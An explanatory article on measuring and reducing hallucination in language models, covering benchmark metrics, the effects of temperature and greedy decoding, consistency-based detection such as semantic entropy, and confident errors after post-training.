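The memoriser's empty string is effectively an abstention, and abstaining is another way around the theorem. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. Their fourth premise makes "I don't know" an error whenever the correct output is something else, but they treat refusals as harmless when they discuss practical implications.

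If models are allowed to refuse, the theorem covers only those that eventually answer a question outside their training data. For any such answer, some ground truth would make it wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids this by combining a question database with a calculator and answering only what it can look up or calculate.

So a system can avoid falsehoods altogether if it can reliably tell which questions it can answer. But people use language models largely to answer questions that nobody has written down in advance, and a model that answers such questions always takes some risk of being wrong. Neither theorem gives the size of that risk for an actual model, so researchers have to measure it.

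### Measuring errors in factual recall

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know without searching the web or using other tools. Its questions cover law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities, and require short, exact answers. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

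A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four categories, the three main measures are

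accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score gives one point for a correct answer and takes one away for an incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because its denominator leaves out the correct answers. It is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, so it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply the rate by the share of responses that are not correct:

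share answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis launched a new version of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, run at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% are partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which for Fable 5.2 is about 12/21, or 57%. Reading that rate as the share of its answers that are false would overestimate its errors almost fivefold.

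Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, one of the two lowest. It therefore answers at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, or about 2% if its accuracy is around 48%. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, because its net score would exceed the 64 of the third-ranked entry, another setting of Fable 5.2.

These figures probably overstate how often the models get ordinary factual questions wrong, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. But a model may guess more in everyday use, when it isn't instructed to abstain.

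Memorised test questions don't seem to have distorted the scores much. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points.

Scores from the first version of the test are not comparable with these. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed.

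### Knowing more or abstaining more

A model can reduce its errors by learning more answers or by abstaining more often. A model that learns more may have fewer non-correct responses, but if it still guesses at the hardest questions, its hallucination rate can stay the same or rise. Abstaining lowers the rate directly and requires no additional knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny compared with the leading models, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%.

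The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model with 48% accuracy and Argon's 4% hallucination rate. The numbers are per 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Cautious model | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

The cautious model makes a sixth as many errors as Fable 5.2 but gives 31 fewer correct answers. Which one is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the net score, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, and Fable 5.2 scores much higher. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the two are almost level, with Fable 5.2 at 43 and the cautious model at 42. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and the cautious model 30. This comparison takes Fable 5.2's behaviour as fixed, although a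 stricter prompt might make it abstain more.

A model that abstained from every question would have a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they originally tested, because only three scored above zero.

Good abstention also requires a model to recognise what it doesn't know. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items but more often gave false answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure painting may have left enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, while an invented one has left none.

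### Errors that remain with web search

Web search can supply facts that a model never learned, which makes the older tests of short factual questions fairly easy. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with search on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. Their main benchmark, HalluHard, therefore uses longer conversations on harder subjects.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. The prompt requires the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three subjects, an automated judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where necessary. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In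 programming, the judge marks the whole response as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package or function.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, which reasons before it answers, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%.

Search helped more in some subjects than others. It cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but the model's rate in programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Search was also better at preventing false references than at making models report real ones accurately. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think one reason is that many papers are available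 mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

They give an example of a claim with a real reference but false content. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A user who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The automated judge is imperfect too. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so differences of a few points between models are not very informative. The benchmark dates from February 2026, before Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Newer and larger models generally did better on it, so the current leaders may well have rates below 30%.

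### Errors in summaries of a supplied text

Summarising doesn't require a model to recall or find information, because everything it needs is in the prompt. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, tests models on more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It instructs each model to use only the article. Vectara's detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

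When Vectara launched this version of its leaderboard, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles produced more errors. These models are about a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to the best rate in late 2026, but they show that a model can reason well and still add unsupported details to a summary.

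The results also depend on the detector. Vectara's own researchers, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe limitations in current detection methods and propose a judge that uses examples labelled by people. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to work from.)

### Why the rates cannot be compared

All three benchmarks report a "hallucination rate", but each gives the models different material and counts different things.

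| | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | HalluHard | Vectara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Material the model can use** | Only what it has learned | What it has learned, plus the web in some tests | The supplied article |
| **What counts as a hallucination** | An answer that differs from the reference answer | A claim whose citation is wrong or doesn't support it; in programming, invented code | A summary that the detector judges unsupported by the article |
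| **The rate is a share of** | Responses that are not correct | Claims; in programming, whole responses | Summaries |
| **Effect of abstaining** | Lowers the rate | A refusal adds no claims to check | Refusals don't count |

A true statement with a bad citation is a hallucination on HalluHard, while AA-Omniscience would accept the same statement without any citation.

The same errors can produce very different hallucination rates depending on what is counted. Suppose a model writes summaries of 20 claims each, and each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported. Its hallucination rate is 1% if we count claims, but about 18% if we count summaries with at least one unsupported claim. We therefore can't use Vectara's 3.3% and HalluHard's 30.2% to work out how much safer it is to have a model summarise a document than research a question.

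## Does turning off random sampling remove hallucination?

Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work so that a model does not randomly pick a less probable answer when its most probable one is correct. But as the Nobel example showed, greedy decoding also repeats the most probable answer when it is false. How much greedy decoding helps therefore depends on how many errors come from random sampling.

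### One question with three possible answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, A, B and C, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. To keep things simple, each answer is a single token. The softmax formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

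If 100 users ask the question at a temperature of 1, about 55 will get A, 33 will get B and 12 will get C. The answers vary because the model assigns some probability to all three.

If A is correct, cooling the model from 1 to 0.5 raises its accuracy from 55% to 71%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. If B is correct, the same changes lower accuracy from 33% to 26% and then to zero. The model now answers A every time, so a varying error has become a persistent one. (In practice, outputs can still differ slightly at temperature zero, for reasons that have nothing to do with the random draw.)

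A developer usually chooses one temperature for many questions, so what matters is how often the top answer is correct. Suppose the model gives these same probabilities on a thousand questions and is well calibrated. The top answer is then correct on 55% of the questions, the second on 33% and the third on 12%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 is right with probability

0.547² + 0.331² + 0.122² = 0.42

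Greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling, cuts the error rate from 58% to 45% and makes the remaining errors repeatable.

*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. Greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling if the average probability of the greedy answer exceeds that of a sampled answer by at least the sum of the two methods' calibration errors. Here the difference is 0.55 − 0.42, or about 13 percentage points, so the guarantee holds if the two calibration errors add up to no more than that. With a worse calibrated model there is no such guarantee, because B might be correct more often than A.

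### How an early token commits the rest of the text

A model builds on the tokens it has already picked, as it did with "Haruki" in the Nobel example. Suppose it is writing a biography of a lawyer and picks "doctor" as the person's occupation. Medical schools and hospitals then become likely continuations, so one wrong token can lead to a paragraph of consistent but false details. Sampling can cause the first mistake by drawing "doctor" when "lawyer" was more probable. But if "doctor" was the most probable token, greedy decoding will make the same mistake every time.

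Random slips also add up over a long text. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. If the chance of drawing the wrong digit is at most γ at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in N digits is at most Nγ. For γ = 0.001 and 100 digits, that is 10%. Temperature changes γ to

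γ' = γ^(1/T) / (γ^(1/T) + (1 − γ)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5, γ' is about one in a million, and the chance of a mistake in 100 digits falls to about one in 10,000. Lowering the temperature is therefore very effective when a model gives the correct token nearly all the probability at every step, as when it copies a long reference number from a document.

Copying can also fail without any random draw. Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to copy strings containing only 0s and strings of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's probabilities for the two kinds became almost the same. It remained likely to copy the 0s correctly, but its chance of reproducing the final 1 fell sharply. With greedy decoding, the model would make the same mistake each time it was given the same string.

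Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because a chatbot receives the earlier conversation as part of its input. On the research questions in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers.

### What top-p and top-k leave in

Developers who want some variety often combine sampling with top-p or top-k, which remove the least likely tokens before the draw. This is useful because a vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens. If 20,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, a model without these filters will pick one of them about once every 50 draws.

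A plausible false answer is usually not among these tokens. In the three-answer example at a temperature of 1, top-p with p = 0.9 removes nothing, because A and B together have only 88% of the probability. With p = 0.8, it removes C and rescales A and B to 62% and 38%. The model then still gives a false answer 38% of the time if A is correct, and can no longer give the right answer if C is correct.

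Chen and colleagues looked at 177 chart questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly with top-k sampling. The most common error, at 43.4%, was a badly wrong number, such as 26,000 instead of 2.6. Only 2.5% of the errors were near-misses with the same meaning as the correct answer.

### Tests in which greedy decoding helped

Those charts came from a larger comparison of greedy decoding with six sampling methods, on questions about images. Most of the questions have a short, definite answer, such as a number, a colour or the letter of a multiple-choice option. On MM-HallBench, a set of 96 hallucination tests, the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B had a hallucination rate of 34% with greedy decoding and 35% to 43% with sampling. Each test accounts for about one percentage point, so the difference between greedy decoding and the best sampling method may be a single answer.

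The accuracy results rest on more data. On 1,920 chart questions, the same model was right 83.1% of the time with greedy decoding. Plain sampling lowered this to 79.6% at a temperature of 0.7, 76.1% at 1 and 48.3% at 2. Chen and colleagues made 27 such comparisons, using three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. They tried several settings for each sampling method and reported the best. Even so, sampling beat greedy decoding only once, by 35.7% to 34.8%, on LLaVA-1.5, the model whose top answers were the worst calibrated.

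They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones, so it can find more probable complete answers than greedy decoding does. It tied with greedy decoding on MM-HallBench but was about two points less accurate on the charts, so searching for more probable answers did not make the answers more reliable.

The results were less clear for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B scored 54.1% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, when it used greedy decoding throughout. Sampling the reasoning and choosing the answer greedily gave between 54.2% and 55.3%. Beam search for the reasoning and greedy decoding for the answer gave 60.9%.

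### Tests in which temperature made little difference

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about short Wikipedia excerpts included in the prompt. To check their main results, they ran two of the models at three temperatures, with three random seeds at each temperature above zero. Qwen3.5-27B answered 91.7% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, 91.6% at 0.5 and 91.0% at 1. The smaller OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 69.7%, 69.4% and 68.8%. Accuracy fell by similarly small amounts when the researchers replaced the names and numbers in the excerpts with invented ones.

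Temperature mattered just as little for obscure facts that models often fail to recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about such facts, using four open-weight models. Each model's share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, gave complete answers to 15.8% of the questions at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1.

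The largest of these studies is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* by Roig (2026), who works for the AI company Kamiwaza. It covers 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The questions are about computer-generated documents, so the correct answers are known exactly. Some are about people or things that do not appear in the documents, to test whether the model will invent an answer.

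Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It gave the lowest rate of invented answers in 47%, and one of the three higher temperatures tested did so in the other 53%. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would give the lowest rate about 75% of the time, so temperature zero did better than chance. Roig's conclusion that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models is therefore misleading. The differences were also small. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the typical gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

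Greedy decoding had a more obvious disadvantage with long documents. When Llama 3.1 8B received 128,000 tokens of text, 14% of its responses at temperature zero ran on until they reached the length limit, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. Roig attributes this to endless loops. Once repeating a phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it, whereas a random draw sometimes picks a different continuation and ends the loop.

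One small experiment even found fewer hallucinations at higher temperatures. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and the rewrites averaged 2.5 detected hallucinations each at temperature 0 and 1.8 at temperature 1. The counts varied so much between documents that the difference may well be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

Temperature can greatly affect accuracy only if the model spreads its probability over several answers and one of them is much more likely to be correct than the others. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) provides data on both conditions. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked each model the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it made the same choice at least nine times. They did not test temperature zero. The table shows four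 of their models on a general-knowledge benchmark.

| Model | Consistent at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.3 | Consistently wrong at T = 1 | Consistently wrong at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base model) | 11% | 42.8% | 59.0% | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 34% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 10% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 50% | 61.6% | 64.5% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 16% | 18% |

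At a temperature of 1, the base version of Llama-3-8B rarely gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Lowering the temperature raised its accuracy by 16 points, so its most likely answers were evidently much better than its average sampled answer. Llama-3.3-70B already gave nearly the same answers every time, so lowering the temperature could change almost nothing.

DeepSeek LLM 7B also varied a great deal, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points. Lowering the temperature made it consistent on many more questions, and it repeated a wrong answer on more than half of these. This result resembles the three-answer example in which B is correct. A developer who measured only consistency would greatly overestimate the improvement.

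Post-training helps explain why the base model gained so much more than its instruct version. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions, using greedy decoding. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. If a one-token answer has probability 0.95, sampling at a temperature of 1 already produces it 95% of the time, so greedy decoding can change at most one such answer in twenty. Many of these confident errors also persist across repeated samples.

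At the other extreme, a model may spread its probability over many answers because it never learned the right one, as with the birthdays. Temperature then doesn't affect accuracy, since greedy decoding picks one of the equally probable dates and repeats it.

Temperature also matters more once it is high enough to make improbable tokens common. Qwen2.5-VL 3B's accuracy on charts fell by 7 points when the temperature rose from zero (greedy decoding) to 1, and by another 28 points from 1 to 2. Some models are sensitive to temperature even below 1. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models by comparing their answers with reference answers. The score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 at temperature zero to 0.47 at 1, while most of the other models' scores changed by no more than 0.02.

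### How many errors come from sampling

By a rough estimate from these experiments, switching from sampling at a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding removed 29% of Qwen2.5-VL 3B's errors on charts, 7% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors on the Wikipedia excerpts and 3% of OLMo's. These are net figures, since greedy decoding also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. Most of the errors remained in every case, so they must come mainly from the probabilities the models assign.

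There is much less evidence for frontier models. Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard without web search, and its average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7, an open-weight reasoning model, had rates between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures. These results suggest that sampling contributes very little to errors in long answers with citations. They don't show whether the same is true of short questions or questions about images, where greedy decoding helped some smaller models.

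Researchers outside the companies now have trouble testing whether turning off random sampling removes hallucination. Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They left Gemini 3 at its default of 1 because Google warns that lower values may cause loops or weaken its reasoning. Anthropic has since removed the setting from some of its models too. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any values users supply for temperature, top-p or top-k.

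## Which hallucinations do consistency checks catch, and which do they miss?

Greedy decoding makes answers consistent by removing random sampling. Other consistency controls sample several answers to the same question and compare them. This can expose a guess, such as when a model asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates. But if a model wrongly names Murakami every time, the comparison won't reveal the error.

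### Voting over several samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed taking a majority vote among a model's answers, which they called self-consistency. They built on chain-of-thought prompting, which uses a few worked examples to get a model to write out its reasoning before its final answer. Their procedure has three steps:

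1. Give the model the same prompt many times, with sampling on.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Different correct ways of solving a maths problem lead to the same answer, while mistakes are less likely to coincide. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B was right 56.5% of the time with greedy decoding and 74.4% when the most common answer among 40 samples was used.

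In most of the temperature experiments, greedy decoding was more accurate than a single sample, but a vote among several samples can be more accurate than either. Greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning, which may lead to an answer that most others don't reach. A vote counts all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the response's probability, adjusted for length, but accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model gave correct and incorrect solutions similar probabilities.

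How much a vote helps on a particular question depends on p, the chance that a single sample is right. With two possible answers and 11 independent samples, the majority is right with probability

sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 11. If p is 60%, the vote is right about 75% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. On a test with equal numbers of these two types of question, accuracy would be 50% with or without the vote, but the vote would make the errors much more repeatable.

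With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right answer even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each, the right answer will win a large enough vote, but if one wrong answer has a 45% chance, that answer will win instead. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which is true only for questions where the right answer is the most probable one.

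### Checking each sentence against other samples

A vote needs short answers that a program can count, so it can't check a biography. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales propose a method for longer text that needs no database and no access to the model's internal probabilities. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Split the response into sentences.
2. Give the model the same prompt several more times, with sampling on.
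3. For each sentence, judge whether each new sample supports it.
4. Score the sentence by the share of samples that do not support it.

Suppose a biography says that a chemist studied in Vienna. If two of ten new samples support this and the other eight name different cities, the sentence scores 0.8, which suggests a hallucination.

The review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to make the comparison, including counting shared word sequences, comparing the answers to questions about the text, using a classifier that detects whether one text implies another, and asking a language model. Asking a language model worked best for Manakul and colleagues, but checking ten sentences against 20 samples this way requires 200 separate queries.

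*SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a much cheaper check based on word counts. It estimates the probability of each token as

(count + 1)/(total + V)

where count is how often the token appears in the response and the samples combined, total is the number of tokens in all of them, and V is the number of different tokens. With 1,000 tokens in total and 400 different ones, "Vienna" has a probability of 0.14% if it appears once and 0.79% if it appears ten times. A low probability makes a token suspicious. The check pools words with very similar meanings, but it ignores word order, so it can miss a false sentence made up of common words.

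Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. SelfCheckGPT identified false sentences better than the methods they compared it with, including some that used token probabilities. They point out that a single score per sentence doesn't show when a sentence is only partly true.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the following procedure:

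1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, use the group's share of the ten answers.
4. Calculate the entropy:

SE = −sum_c P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose ten answers to the Nobel question form three groups: five name Fosse, three name Murakami and two name Ernaux. The semantic entropy is

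−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, whether they all name Fosse or all name Murakami. The formula does not account for which answer is correct, so the result would also be 1.03 nats if five answers named Murakami and three named Fosse.

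The result depends on how the check groups answers by meaning. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave the exact date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked unreliable.

One consistency check for longer text breaks a response into factual claims and generates questions that each claim would answer. It then samples three new answers to each question and calculates the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this check detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

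### How well the checks find varying errors

Researchers usually measure such methods by their AUROC. This is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from exact wordings scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal states. So we can learn a good deal about which answers to distrust by sampling, without labelled examples. Kalai and colleagues tried a similar check on four more recent frontier models, having them abstain if two of their answers disagreed. Every score improved under a penalty for errors.

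Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They say the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

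They infer that confabulations were a major part of the errors in their tests, because the classifier did worse than the consistency check even though it could in principle detect other errors too. This is weak evidence, since a poor classifier would give the same result. The tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, and newer models may make a different mix of errors.

### Confident errors after post-training

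Huang and colleagues argue that post-training produces many errors that consistency checks can't find. They compared five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from two factual benchmarks, PopQA and TriviaQA. An answer counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Qwen3-8B, for example, named Yukio Mishima instead of Yasunari Kawabata as the winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature, with an average probability of 99.1%.

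The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of confident right and wrong answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Share of confident answers that are wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 3% | 26% |
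| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 4% | 23% |

Post-training made the models more confident in general, which explains part of the increase. Mistral-7B's confident correct answers, for instance, rose from 2,378 to 4,133. The last two columns account for this and still show a large change. A high probability was a good sign that a base model was right, but up to a quarter of the post-trained models' confident answers were wrong.

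Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between pairs of responses, and 852 after reinforcement learning.

The effect of the training is hard to separate from the effect of the chat format, the special markers that surround a user's message. To separate them, the researchers gave three post-trained models a question without the markers. The paper's table on prompt formats shows that Mistral-7B still made 13.7 times as many confident errors as its base version, LLaMA-3-8B 6.0 times as many and Qwen3-8B 4.1 times as many. The introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.

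The same table gives Qwen3-8B a ratio of 10.0 with the chat format, while the main results give it 35.4. These disagreements make the exact ratios unreliable, though the ratios all point in the same direction. The paper also attributes most of the increase to the changed parameters, but its own counts don't support this. Without the chat format, only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA.

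### What happens when the model answers again

Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each confident error at a temperature of 0.7 and reported that 68.4% of the errors repeated. They presented this as a figure for post-trained models in general, but a more detailed table shows that it is for Mistral-7B. The figure for Qwen3-8B was 72.3%.

At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 44.1% and 49.5%. These figures are compatible with an average token probability of at least 95%, because small chances of a different token add up over an answer. A four-token answer averaging 95% per token has a total probability of 0.95^4, or 81%. The extra randomness mostly produced other wrong answers, and the correct answer appeared in only about 12% of Mistral's samples and 11% of Qwen's.

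The paper reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones, which is almost no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues obtained their 0.79 on post-trained models too, so the near-chance result does not hold for post-trained models in general. If it did, semantic entropy would be useless for the assistants that people use.

The choice of answers may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues report the 0.51 while discussing confident errors, but don't make clear whether it covers all answers or only confident ones. When they measured agreement among samples for confident answers alone, its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Selecting answers with a high probability removes most of the variation that a consistency check relies on. The results are therefore strong evidence that the checks fail on confident errors, but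 weaker evidence that they fail on post-trained models' errors in general.

### Where the confidence appears inside the model

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted to logits. The logit lens applies this conversion to the output of earlier layers to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

Huang and colleagues compared confident right and wrong answers in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. In both cases, the gap between the two highest logits stayed near zero through layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the second most probable token. Because the gap developed so similarly for right and wrong answers, the researchers conclude that confident errors give no early warning.

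In another experiment, however, they trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a base Mistral-7B and two versions with further preference training. The classifiers distinguished confident right answers from confident errors with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. This suggests that the internal states contain some information about correctness that neither the logit lens nor repeated sampling reveals, but users who see only the model's text cannot use it.

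When Mistral made confident errors on PopQA, which has many obscure facts, the correct answer's median rank among possible tokens was 42, compared with 6 on TriviaQA. A token that improbable is unlikely to appear in a few more samples.

### Attempts to remove confident errors

Huang and colleagues tested several defences that leave the model's parameters unchanged, requiring each to keep at least 97% of the confident correct answers. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a vote over ten samples reduced confident errors by 6.8%, from 324 to 302. The best method, which contrasts the predictions of late and intermediate layers, removed 8.3% of them.

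Defences that broke the 97% rule could remove many more errors. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" if it was unsure eliminated 74.8% of its confident errors, along with 34.8% of its confident correct answers. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but about 74% of the full set of confident answers were right. At that rate, the instruction would remove roughly 20 errors and 26 correct answers per 100 confident answers, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is appreciably greater than the benefit of a right one.

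The researchers also propose a change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of post-training. DPO uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

−ln σ(βΔ)

Here σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model from its starting point towards the preferred response. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps rewarding a larger shift, even if the original model couldn't distinguish the true response from the false one.

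The proposed fix replaces βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and a cap:

M = M_0 exp(−γH/ln|V|)

H is the entropy of the original model's probabilities for the next token, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With the settings in the main text, M_0 = 3.8 and γ = 1, the cap is 3.8 when the original model gives one token all the probability and 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. Once βΔ reaches the cap, that pair of responses has no further effect on training.

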